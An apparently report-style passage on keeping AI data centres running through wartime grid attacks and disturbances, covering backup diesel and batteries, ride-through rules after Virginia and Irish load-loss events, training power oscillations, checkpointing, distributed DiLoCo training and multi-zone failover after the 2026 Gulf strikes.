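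Pumps for liquid-cooled racks have to run from the UPS because they can't stop while the generators start. At most sites, chillers use too much power to run from the UPS, and they take minutes to restart, so operators keep a tank of cold water to provide cooling in the meantime. Removing 100 MW of heat takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. Five minutes' supply is about 700 cubic metres, more than a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool.

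### Fuel for two days

Suppose the site draws 100 MW, cooling included, and its batteries have to last five minutes. The energy they must hold is

100 MW × 5/60 hours = 8.3 MWh

A large diesel generator burns about 0.26 litres per kilowatt-hour, so 48 hours takes

100,000 kW × 48 hours × 0.26 litres/kWh = 1.25 million litres

That would fill about 42 road tankers of 30,000 litres each. An operator can store this much on site, and many store enough for one or two days. Resupply is harder, because once the tanks run low the site needs a tanker every 69 minutes, day and night.

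Suppliers could probably manage 21 deliveries a day in a local outage, but in a regional blackout every data centre in the area would need diesel at once. Song and colleagues list 11,300 MW of operating data centre capacity in Virginia. At full power on diesel, those sites would burn about 70 million litres a day, which is more than 2,300 tankers and over a tenth of daily US diesel use. Frankfurt's 800 MW would need about 166 tankers a day.

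War makes fuel deliveries even less reliable. Fuel depots are targets, and they need electricity to load tankers. The army, hospitals and water companies also need diesel, and a government that rations it is unlikely to give priority to a data centre running a chatbot. A steady queue of tankers on one access road is easy for a drone operator to find. In these conditions a delivery contract is much less dependable than a full tank, so a sensible plan relies only on the fuel already on site and any priority the government has promised in writing.

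Manufacturers rate many backup generators for *emergency standby*, which under the usual international standard means up to 200 hours a year at an average of no more than 70 percent of rated power. Rolling outages of 16 hours a day would use up those hours in less than two weeks. Operators who expect a winter of such outages need engines with a continuous rating, and mechanics and spare parts for 40 of them. Stored diesel also collects water and microbes that clog filters, and the wrong grade turns waxy in severe cold.

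When the grid returns, the site should wait for the voltage to settle and then move back to grid power one hall at a time. Some grid operators limit how fast large customers may change their demand. Song and colleagues give limits of 10 MW a minute in Alberta and 60 MW a minute in Denmark, so a 100 MW site would need ten minutes in Alberta and under two in Denmark. If more strikes are likely, the operator should keep the generators running until the batteries are full again.

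### When every site leaves the grid at once

A data centre that switches to its own power during a disturbance protects its servers, but the grid suddenly loses a large customer. Power stations then produce more than customers are using, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because the equipment that supported it under heavy demand is still connected. *Ride-through* means staying connected to the grid and continuing to run during a short disturbance.

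The loss of 1,500 MW in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 began with a failed surge arrester on one transmission line. Breakers disconnected the line, then repeatedly reconnected it to check whether the fault had cleared, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted long enough to threaten the servers, but many UPS systems at the affected sites switched to generators after three dips within a minute, and the sites stayed on generators until someone switched them back by hand. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, published its findings on the event in January 2025.

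A loss of about the same size followed in February 2025, and one more than twice as large on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a conductor came loose on another line in Northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. Wharton (2026) gives the timeline in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. The breakers cleared the fault within three cycles of the alternating current (a twentieth of a second), both the first time and each time they reclosed. Even so, data centre demand fell by 2,970 MW within 24 seconds of the first trip, and by another 1,099 MW about a minute later.

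PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* explains that the first wave removed so much demand that the voltage rose, which caused the second wave of data centres to disconnect. Total demand across PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8 percent. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, against a normal 60. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

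No one lost power in this event, but it happened on a healthy grid that is part of a much larger one. Ireland's grid is far smaller, and the trade news site Utility Dive lists four similar drops there.

| Date | Place | Demand lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2022 | Ireland | 74 MW |
| 13 December 2022 | Ireland | 204 MW |
| 10 July 2024 | Virginia | about 1,500 MW |
| 26 January 2025 | Ireland | 321 MW |
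| 17 February 2025 | Virginia | about 1,500 MW |
| 8 May 2025 | Ireland | 387 MW |
| 22 July 2026 | Virginia | about 3,800 MW |

Average demand on the whole island of Ireland is around 5,000 MW, so the drop of May 2025 was nearly 8 percent of it, about twice the share that PJM lost in 2026. A grid that has already lost power stations and lines to missiles would have less to steady it than either. One damaged line near a cluster of data centres could then do far more harm than the attacker paid for, without anyone touching the data centres. (Swings in the power that training runs draw can also disturb the grid, and an attacker might exploit those as well.)

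### The rules in late 2026

NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted the many losses of computing demand NERC had analysed since 2022. In May, NERC issued its third-ever alert at the highest level. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asks grid companies to take seven actions, including installing fault recorders, working with data centres to improve ride-through, and testing new sites before they open. Where possible, the tests should raise and lower the supply voltage by 10 percent with the computers installed and running. Companies had to report their progress to NERC, but they face no penalty if they don't take these actions.

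In July, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for data centres by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. NERC's standards will become enforceable if FERC approves them.

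NERC's first standards will cover connection requirements and the data that planners need, according to Wharton, but not how deep or long a dip data centres must ride through. A further standard is expected to set that minimum in 2027, and FERC wants a work plan for this next phase by 1 March.

Regional rules are moving faster. The Texas utility regulator approved ride-through rules for data centres in July (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve requirements that would keep large computing sites connected during disturbances (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*). MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has also proposed requirements for customers above 50 MW. Its proposal has a separate class for sites with at least 25 MW of computing equipment,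 so MISO can apply some requirements specifically to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). Outside the United States, Song and colleagues list Alberta, Denmark, France and the Dutch operator TenneT as already requiring ride-through, while Britain and the Tokyo region do not.

NERC's standards will apply only to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, which would exclude a typical inference site. Its draft in May had lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. Under the new limit, twenty 30 MW sites with the same UPS settings could together disconnect 600 MW of load from the grid without any of them breaking the standard.

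Ireland's grid operators have proposed a compromise. According to Utility Dive, a data centre could switch to its batteries during a voltage dip but would generally have to restore at least 90 percent of its earlier demand within 500 milliseconds of the voltage recovering. Much of this is a matter of UPS settings and battery wear, so it should cost many sites little. Under repeated strikes, though, a data centre operator may not want to reconnect half a second after each one. The operator would do better to agree in advance with the grid company that the site may disconnect gradually when an attack is expected. This gives power stations time to adjust, and in Ukraine air-raid warnings often come early enough to allow it.

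### Running on less power

A site can make its batteries and diesel last longer by drawing less power. Capping GPU power is a good first step, because Meta found that limiting its GPUs to 80 percent of their maximum power reduces performance by a smaller percentage than electricity use. Software can apply the cap in seconds, so it makes sense to do so as soon as the UPS takes over. If the site's draw falls from 100 to 80 MW, a battery that would have lasted five minutes lasts more than six.

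The operator next pauses jobs that can wait, such as training runs, model tests and overnight data processing. If that isn't enough, the operator switches off racks. For power cuts beyond about 20 percent, switching off some racks is usually better than lowering the power cap on all of them, because a running server needs power for its memory and network connections however slowly its processors work. Operators need to know which racks belong together, since a large model may be spread over several, and switching off one would leave the others drawing power without doing useful work.

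The 1.25 million litres of fuel that last two days at 100 MW would last four days at 50 MW and ten at 20 MW, as long as the operator also shuts down surplus generators and runs the rest near full load, where they burn less per kilowatt-hour. In a long outage, running only the most important fifth of the work, chosen in advance, would therefore keep the site going longer than a second tank farm of the same size.

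In May 2025, the start-up Emerald AI tested the first two steps on a working cluster in Phoenix, Arizona, with Oracle, NVIDIA and the local electricity company, Salt River Project. Its software grouped jobs by how much delay their owners would accept, then slowed or paused the flexible ones. This cut the 256-GPU cluster's power draw by 25 percent for three hours of high electricity demand, while still meeting the service levels agreed for each job.

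The result is encouraging, but the cluster drew well under half a megawatt, the cut was planned, and some of the jobs could wait. A site that only answers users' questions has less work to postpone. Emerald AI then ran a trial in London with National Grid, the British network company, and in August 2025 Google signed agreements with two American electricity companies to reduce machine-learning work when demand peaks. These schemes mainly help when a grid is short of power for a few hours, a situation close to the rolling outages Ukrainian businesses face. When supply is lost suddenly, the software has only seconds to respond, so batteries have to power the site until it does.

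Bashir and colleagues point out that data centres already have battery inverters and job schedulers that can adjust power demand over milliseconds to hours. They see the obstacle as the computing and electricity industries being poorly equipped to coordinate. In its alert, NERC asks grid operators to set up direct contact with data centres for giving instructions in an emergency. To work during an attack, that contact needs its own backup power and a route that does not depend on the public internet.

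In *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that not every site has enough batteries to do all this, that batteries hold limited energy, and that equipment on the customer's side cannot fix some electrical interactions with the grid.

### What hardening buys

Song and colleagues put the cost of building a data centre in Virginia at $11–12 million per MW, or about $1.1–1.2 billion for 100 MW. The costs below are round figures for comparison with that total, and actual quotes vary widely.

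| Measure for a 100 MW site | Outage it answers | Rough cost | New weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas turbines or engines | Rolling outages, long loss of the grid | $150–250 million | Pipeline and compressor stations |
| Batteries for four hours | Dips, short cuts, slow generator starts | $40–100 million | Battery fires |
| Microgrid controls | Loss of the wider grid, given enough local generation | About $15 million, plus the generation | The control software |
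| Small nuclear reactor | Years of weak grid supply | $1.5–2 billion at first-unit prices | The reactor and its safety systems |
| Second substation on a separate, buried route | Arson, or a strike on one route | Tens of millions | Cable joints, which take longer to repair |
| Spare transformer stored elsewhere | A destroyed transformer | $3–10 million | The store and the road from it |
| Shielding against electromagnetic pulse | A nuclear explosion at high altitude, or a microwave weapon nearby | Tens of millions in a new building | Any unfiltered cable or open door |

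A spare transformer is probably the best value. A single drone could close a data centre for years by destroying its only transformer, even if the rest of the site is undamaged. A spare might bring the site back in weeks, provided that it has the right voltages and a haulier can still move a load of more than 100 tonnes. Storing the spare beside the working transformer would save on transport, but the same strike could then destroy both.

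A second route helps only if it is really separate. Buried cables are harder to burn than those on the cable bridge in Berlin, but their faults take longer to find and repair. Dispersing the equipment means placing two substations on opposite sides of the site, each able to carry the load alone. Ukraine has surrounded transformers with stone-filled baskets and concrete, which stop fragments and many drones but not a direct hit from a heavy missile.

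Gas turbines free a site from tanker deliveries and the electricity grid, but they make it dependent on a pipeline. Last winter's strikes on Ukrainian gas production showed that gas supplies can be attacked too. Engines that can also burn diesel are a sensible precaution, because a site can store diesel far more easily than gas. Operators should also check how much of the load their on-site generation can carry. According to Xie and colleagues, the 1,200 MW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has permits for about 360 MW of gas turbines, which could carry less than a third of its load if the grid failed.

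Song and colleagues report that since December 2025 Ireland's grid operator has required new data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more to provide their own generation, on site or nearby. The rule is meant to ease a power shortage, but the same equipment could serve as wartime backup if its owner also pays for a way to run it without the grid.

Batteries work very well for short outages but poorly for long ones. To get through outages of 16 hours a day on batteries alone, the site would need 1,600 MWh of storage, which would cost $160–400 million at $100–250 per kilowatt-hour. It would also have only eight hours a day to recharge, which would take 200 MW on top of the 100 MW the site uses. That is three times its normal supply, which a grid operator already cutting off customers is unlikely to provide.

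Large battery rooms are also a fire risk. In September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving UPS batteries. More than 600 government systems went down, and the fire destroyed a storage system holding officials' work files, which had no copy elsewhere. Putting batteries in separate buildings, well away from the computing halls, limits the damage from accidents and drone attacks.

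A *microgrid* is a local network with its own generation that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. Its controls must balance generation and demand within seconds, because there is no large grid to absorb mistakes. Those controls are also a target for hackers, who attacked control systems at Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025. The operator should be able to run the generators by hand and should practise doing so with the control network unplugged.

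Small reactors are the least useful option in the table for anyone planning before the 2030s. Ontario's first 300 MW unit, the furthest along in the West, had a budget of 7.7 billion Canadian dollars in 2025, including works shared with later units, and should be ready around 2030. A reactor would not need frequent fuel deliveries, but it has to stop for refuelling and inspection, so the site would still need another power source. It may also have to reduce power or shut down when the grid fails, as Ukrainian nuclear plants have done after mass attacks. Many new designs can cool themselves after a shutdown without outside power. Even so, few governments would want a reactor next to a building that an enemy has reason to bomb.

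Shielding against an electromagnetic pulse is the measure that the fewest data centres need. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a very fast pulse that can destroy electronics, followed by a slow one that drives damaging currents through long power lines and into transformers. A metal enclosure with filters on every cable protects the computers from the fast pulse. It adds a few percent to the cost of a new building, and far more to that of an existing one. A command centre that has to work after a nuclear attack needs this shielding. It makes little sense for a commercial service, because most of its users' phones and routers would be unprotected and a single door propped open can let the pulse in.

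## Protecting a training run from power loss and unsteady supply

The processors in a training run work in step, so one failed server can stop the run even if batteries and generators keep the data centre powered through a blackout. Working in step also makes the site's power draw rise and fall sharply every few seconds, which strains the electrical equipment and the grid.

### Why one fault stops the whole run

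In the standard method, groups of processors each hold a copy of the model and work on different batches of data. At every step, each group calculates how the weights should change, then the groups average their results over the network and apply the same change to every copy. No group can start the next step until the average is ready. If one processor fails, thousands of others wait while software finds the fault, brings in a spare machine and reloads the last checkpoint.

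Larger runs fail more often. If one processor fails on average every T hours, a run on N processors fails about every T / N hours. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run used 16,384 H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 186 minutes. That is only about one interruption per GPU every six years, including network and software faults. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes even without an attack.

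Ardestani and colleagues found that lowering one server's power limit slows the whole job, and that the other GPUs then draw less power because they spend more time waiting. They recommend spreading a power reduction evenly over all the GPUs in a job, since a deep reduction to a few slows the job more. If one hall loses half its supply, an operator should therefore either slow the whole run a little or take that hall out of it. Meta also prepared its servers to return to a preset safe limit by themselves if the software that sets these limits stops sending its regular signal.

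### How training disturbs the grid

While the processors exchange results, they have little to compute, and an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*). Power draw also swings when a job starts, saves a checkpoint or crashes. In the paper's power trace of a 40 MW cluster, the fastest change was 193.7 MW a second, when a fault stopped the job. A good 200 MW gas turbine for balancing the grid may be able to change its output by only 0.5 MW a second.

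A large grid can easily absorb a single drop of 40 MW, but repeated swings are more dangerous because grids have natural rhythms. Generators in one region tend to swing against those in another, like weights joined by a spring, with each cycle taking between 1.5 and 10 seconds. These oscillations normally die away, but a load that varies at the same rhythm can build them up. Training steps commonly take one to ten seconds, which covers much of the same range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 disturbance in which a steam turbine in Florida oscillated by 200 MW every four seconds. It lasted 18 minutes and caused swings of 50 MW in New England, at the other end of the grid.

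Chaudhary and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s, each falling from 700 watts to 100, produce a swing of 66.7 MW at the grid connection after allowing for losses in the power supplies. If the processors compute for 80 percent of each step, the main sine wave in this on-off pattern has an amplitude, ΔP, of 24.9 MW. When its rhythm exactly matches the grid's, the power flowing between the two regions swings by

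B × ΔP / (2ζ) = 0.639 × 24.9 MW / (2 × 0.03) = 265 MW

in each direction. Here ζ is the damping ratio, which describes how quickly an oscillation dies away, and B depends on how the grid's generators are divided between the regions. The values are for a standard model of the New England grid with light damping. The line between the regions would thus carry a swing about ten times as large as the one that caused it.

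For the same grid, Chaudhary and colleagues calculate that the largest safe cluster is 66,900 GPUs with light damping and 222,900 with good damping. Changing the length of a training step by less than a second reduces the disturbance to grid frequency by a factor of 7.4, and operators can do this by adjusting how much data each step processes. The size limits are deliberately cautious because the method assumes that power switches instantly between two levels, while real swings are less regular.

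An attack on the grid would tighten these limits. The safe cluster size at resonance is proportional to the damping, the natural frequency and the energy stored in the grid's spinning generators, so it falls when the grid loses power stations. Losing lines or generators also shifts the natural frequency, so a step length that was safe before a mass strike may not be safe afterward. The operator should ask the grid company to repeat the calculation after such a strike.

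*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) simulated three grids and found that some locations are much more sensitive than others to the same load. Large enough swings in load produced oscillations that grew without limit in an otherwise stable grid. Two data centres could reinforce each other's effect or partly cancel it, depending on their locations and timing. Inference usually causes smaller swings than training because fewer servers work in step.

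Grid companies have begun to see these rhythms in their own measurements. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of recordings by Dominion, the Virginia electricity company, that showed data centre demand pulsing every 2.5 seconds. Engineers had first mistaken the pulses for a fault in the grid's stability. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* lists "significant oscillations" that develop within seconds as one reason for NERC's alert in May. Scientists from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI had warned in 2025 that power swings from AI could physically damage the grid, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

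Southern Company, which supplies power to much of the south-eastern United States, now limits how much a site's power draw may swing. The limit is 10 MW for swings at 0.1 to 5 Hz and 2.5 MW for faster swings up to 55 Hz. If each GPU's draw swings by 249 watts, the figure given by Chaudhary and colleagues, an unsmoothed training run on more than about 40,000 H100s would break the 10 MW limit.

### Ways to smooth the load

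The cheapest remedy is to keep the GPUs busy while they wait. Meta's software fills the gaps with meaningless calculations, which can draw up to 800 watts per GPU, and reduces them when it detects that the real job needs the processor. Meta left the software running all the time because its power sensors were too slow to switch it on at the right moment. NVIDIA has built similar functions into its firmware. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, these limit how fast power rises when a job starts and burn extra power when it ends, so that power falls gradually.

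Energy storage in the rack smooths the load without giving the processors unnecessary work. The EasyRider system from Jensen and colleagues puts coils and capacitors between the rack and its supply to absorb changes lasting up to about 50 milliseconds. For slower changes it uses an *active filter*, a circuit that measures the rack's current and immediately charges or discharges a battery to offset any change. The fast control is entirely in hardware, so it keeps working if the training software crashes. Separate software keeps the battery about half full so that it can absorb or supply power.

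A larger battery at the site's grid connection can smooth the total load and supply backup power. Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, point out that such batteries usually receive instructions over a communications network, and the delay makes them worse at following fast swings in load. They propose measuring the load directly and predicting its present value from the delayed signal. You, Lou and Yang (2026), in *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*, pair the battery with a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but responds faster.

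| Remedy | Result | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work on GPUs | Training pulses removed; job less than 3% slower | Large training cluster at Meta | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Changes to Google's compiler | Swings 47% smaller | Google's result, with well-chosen settings | Lyu and colleagues |
| EasyRider | Change held to 10% of rated power a second | 10 kW prototype | Jensen and colleagues |
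| Site battery | 40–60% of the swings offset; one deployment cut variability by 70% | Earlier study; battery manufacturer | Lyu and colleagues |
| Site battery with supercapacitor | Disturbance to generators' frequency cut by over 80% | Simulation | You and colleagues |

Meta's result is the most convincing because it comes from a real cluster large enough to cause the problem. But its method wastes electricity, which matters most when the site is running on stored diesel. In a test on two old GPUs, EasyRider used 19 percent less energy than filler work. The prototype's parts cost $3,500, and at the same price per watt, equipping one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks would add less than 1.25 percent to the rack's cost. But such a rack draws at least twelve times as much power as the prototype can supply, so the design still needs testing at full size.

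Rack storage is useful under attack because it needs no signal from elsewhere, and a failed unit leaves only one rack's power draw unsmoothed. A site battery is a single point of failure for the whole campus and does not protect the wiring between it and the racks from power swings. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) treats the two as complementary, since capacitors in the rack cover milliseconds to seconds and site batteries cover minutes. Song and colleagues likewise see software smoothing as a useful first layer that needs support from other measures.

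The simulated results deserve caution because researchers have mostly tested their remedies on unproven models. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents and found no model of a particular data centre that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance that was not used to fit it. Operators should also test smoothing while the site runs on its own generators. If the test goes badly, pausing the run until the grid returns is safer than continuing on generators.

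### When a tenant causes the swings

Cloud providers rent processors to customers they may know little about. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, July 2026) showed that a customer with ordinary access could disturb a site's power supply by varying a GPU workload, without breaking into any control system. The disturbance could then trip protective equipment and shut down servers, including other customers'.

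The small hardware test used an 8 kW local supply with a grid simulator, a solar inverter, a UPS, household appliances and three workstations containing six GPUs. About 40 percent of the power came from simulated solar panels. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fast variation, but slower disturbances passed through. Voltage ripple inside the UPS rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the suggested limit, and the current the UPS drew from the supply became more distorted.

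Simulations have produced more alarming results. In a 1 MW local grid that drew 90 percent of its power from solar panels and similar sources, 1,000 manipulated GPUs made the grid unstable and raised current distortion to 46.8 percent, compared with a guideline of 13 percent. In a model of the European transmission network, a disturbance affecting 2 percent of demand set off failures that cut off about 81 percent of demand.

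The simulations assume that all the GPUs act in perfect unison and make up about a quarter of the local load. An attacker would need a similar share of a large site to have the same effect, and few tenants could rent that much unnoticed. Tampering with the code in a large customer's own training job might be more realistic. The European result shows what a cascade could do once it has started, but it is much weaker evidence that a tenant could start one.

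Ji and colleagues recommend defences in both the computers and the power supply. Providers can look for unusual GPU activity and for jobs that change their load together, and check that nobody has altered training code or job-scheduling software. Batteries, supercapacitors and filters can absorb the disturbance whatever its cause, so equipment bought to handle ordinary swings in training load also helps against an attack. Routine power monitoring detected the attack poorly because it averages readings over too long a period, but dedicated electrical sensors did much better.

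### How often to save

A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the running averages that the training software uses to update them. In a common set-up, the checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights has a checkpoint of about 1 terabyte, seven times the size of the finished model at 16 bits.

Saving too rarely loses work when the run fails, and saving too often wastes time. Let δ be the time a save takes, τ the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. The run spends a share δ/τ of its time saving. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and so costs τ/2 of repeated work, once in every M. The total share of time lost is

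L = δ/τ + τ/(2M)

This is smallest where its derivative, −δ/τ² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives

τ = √(2δM) and L = √(2δ/M)

The table applies the rule to the failure rate of Llama 3 and to the higher rate expected with 100,000 GPUs.

| Time to save | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 186 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |
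| 5 seconds | 186 minutes | 6 minutes | 3% |
| 5 seconds | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 7% |

Saving checkpoints faster is clearly worthwhile. One way is to copy each checkpoint into the memory of neighbouring servers and write it to disk while training continues. The copy in memory survives the loss of one server, but not a power failure in the whole hall.

The rule leaves out the time needed to restart. If each restart takes ten minutes, the run loses about another 5 percent of its time with a failure every 186 minutes, and another 33 percent with one every 30 minutes. At the higher failure rate, restarting takes more time than saving progress and repeating lost work combined. Google shortened these delays when it trained Gemini 2.5, according to its 2025 technical report. When a group of processors failed, the run continued on the others, and an interruption lasted tens of seconds instead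 of ten minutes or more. The processors spent 93.4 percent of the run computing.

The checkpoint rule assumes that failures are independent and random and occur at a steady rate, but attacks come in waves. A power failure also stops every server at once, and the restart has to wait for the power to return. The operator should therefore save on a warning, such as an air-raid alert or a switch to UPS power, as well as on a timer. Five minutes of battery power is enough for a one-minute save if the storage servers and the network are also on the UPS. The run then loses almost no work, however long the blackout lasts.

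The rule also assumes that the checkpoint survives. A strike on the building, like the attack on the Russian company Yandex's supercomputers, could destroy the saved copy along with the processors. Sending a 1-terabyte checkpoint to another site over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 13 minutes, so the remote copy cannot be as recent as a local one saved every 8 minutes. An hourly remote copy would be practical and would limit the loss to little more than an hour's work.

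### Training across distant sites

Copying checkpoints saves the work already done, but training cannot resume until the operator finds other processors. Spreading the run over several sites avoids this wait, since the remaining sites can continue training. The network makes this difficult, because standard training exchanges results at every step.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the number of exchanges. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Each site starts from the same weights, θ, and trains its own copy for H steps on its own data. The sites then calculate how far their copies have moved on average:

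Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

where M is now the number of sites and θₘ is the copy at site m. A second round of optimisation applies this average change to the shared weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues from the result.

Suppose that the sites have to exchange 20 gigabytes, the size of 10 billion 16-bit weights, and that a step takes ten seconds. The average rate each site needs is

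- at every step: 20 GB × 8 / 10 s = 16 gigabits a second
- every 500 steps: 20 GB × 8 / 5,000 s = 32 megabits a second

The lower rate is about a third of what a good low-orbit satellite terminal can receive, though such terminals send more slowly. A model with a trillion weights would need 100 times as much, or 3.2 gigabits a second, which a business fibre line can still carry. A later version sends the model in fragments at different times, so the link carries a steady flow instead of the whole model at once.

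Early versions still made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of processors, called a *learner*, keeps training without pause. A central program, the *syncer*, collects fragments from whichever learners are available, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result. It can proceed with only one learner, but it briefly waits for others when there is time to spare.

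In a test with two types of chip running at different speeds, taking each learner's result as soon as it arrived reduced the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the short wait brought it back to 37.0 without leaving any processors idle.

The team then simulated random chip failures, assuming each chip fails about once a year. This is roughly six times the interruption rate of the Llama 3 run. The table shows the share of time the cluster was doing useful work.

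| Simulated chips | Whole run stops at each failure | Run continues on fewer chips | Eight separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Training with eight learners hardly changed model quality. With 1.2 million simulated chips, a model of 5 billion weights trained this way scored 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the same model trained in the usual synchronised way under the same failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model of 12 billion weights was trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than synchronised training, and the model matched the quality of one trained in a single data centre. These models are small beside the trillion-weight models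 now in use, although Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with standard training as models grow.

If a site fails mid-run, the syncer leaves it out and the others continue. The run loses only what that site had learned since its last exchange. When the site returns, it copies the current state from another learner and rejoins. If one of eight equal sites never returns, the run should take about 14 percent longer unless the operator can find replacement processors. The replacements can be a different type of chip, and learners can join at any time. In one experiment, doubling the number of learners for part of a run cut the training time by a quarter.

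The simulated failures were random faults in individual chips, which are much milder than an attack on a whole site. The design also depends on the syncer, which runs on ordinary servers that Douillard and colleagues treat as highly stable. An attacker who knew where those servers were would have good reason to strike them first. An operator in a war zone should keep a second syncer ready at another site, with recent copies of the shared weights and the momentum, and practise switching to it. The sites should also be on different grids, because rotating power cuts like Ukraine's can affect every region of a country at once.

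## Moving services to other sites and rationing the capacity left

A training run that loses a site can continue more slowly on the others, but users of an inference service notice an outage within seconds. *Failover* means moving a service from a failed site or link to a working one. In 2026, strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Kyiv and central Russia tested failover against attackers who chose which sites to hit.

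### What to do when a site goes down

Before moving a service to a second site, the operator has to confirm that the first has stopped. Monitoring software typically contacts each site every few seconds and treats several missed replies in a row as a failure, but a broken link also stops replies. If the second site takes over while the first is still running, both may accept changes from users, and their records will no longer agree. Engineers call this *split brain* and usually prevent it with a majority rule. In a group of three sites, each accepts changes only while it can reach at least one of the others.

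The rule works well when one site fails. When two fail, the survivor's software cannot distinguish two destroyed sites from a break in its own links, so it rejects all changes even if its machines are undamaged. Someone then has to check by another route, such as phoning the guards at the other sites, before overriding the rule.

Next, the operator redirects traffic by replacing the failed site's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Devices commonly store the old address for one to five minutes and keep trying to reach the failed site during that time.

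A trained model is easier to move than most software because its weights do not change as people use it. A trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits. Loading it from fast storage at 10 gigabytes a second takes just over three minutes, while fetching it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes 27 minutes. Every site that might have to run the model should therefore keep a copy of the weights on disk.

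Users' accounts, documents and past conversations are harder to move because they change all the time. The operator can copy each change to a second site before confirming it to the user (*synchronous* copying) or shortly afterwards (*asynchronous* copying). Synchronous copying loses no confirmed changes in a strike, but each change has to wait for a round trip between the sites, which takes about a millisecond over 100 km of fibre and far longer between continents. Asynchronous copying works at any distance but loses the last seconds or minutes of changes. If only a backup survives, restoring a petabyte from it takes 22 hours over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Login records, encryption keys and settings should be restored first because nothing else works without them, and photo archives can be restored later.

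The operator then decides which functions get the remaining processors and tells users which functions are unavailable. Telling them requires a channel that does not depend on the failed sites. Drone strikes on Yandex, the Russian internet company, also disrupted its support tools, and it asked users to write to its social media accounts instead, according to *«Яндекс» заявил, что максимально ускорит восстановление дата-центров* (Manukian, 2026). A clear notice also stops some users from retrying every few seconds, which can overload the sites that still work.

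### The Gulf: two zones lost out of three

Cloud companies divide each region into *availability zones*, each made up of one or more data centres built to fail independently of the other zones. Amazon keeps a region's zones within 100 km of each other, close enough for synchronous copying. Its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three zones.

On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes, "objects" hit a data centre in one of these zones and started a fire. According to Amazon's status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire brigade then shut off both the building's power and its generators. Stored fuel cannot keep a site running when firefighters forbid the use of its generators. A second zone also failed, and about 60 of Amazon's cloud services stopped working properly in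 the region.

Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged equipment at a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the machines, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

A region that can lose one zone cannot necessarily lose two. Suppose a company has n equal sites and loads them so that it can lose k of them and still serve everyone. If it actually loses m sites, where m is larger than k, the share of the load it can still serve is

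(n − m) / (n − k)

If a service runs in three zones with enough capacity to survive losing one, losing two leaves (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or half, of the capacity it needs. The last zone may do even worse, because software that needs a majority of zones to agree stops accepting changes. Customers who had put everything in one zone to save money had nothing running if that zone was one of the two lost.

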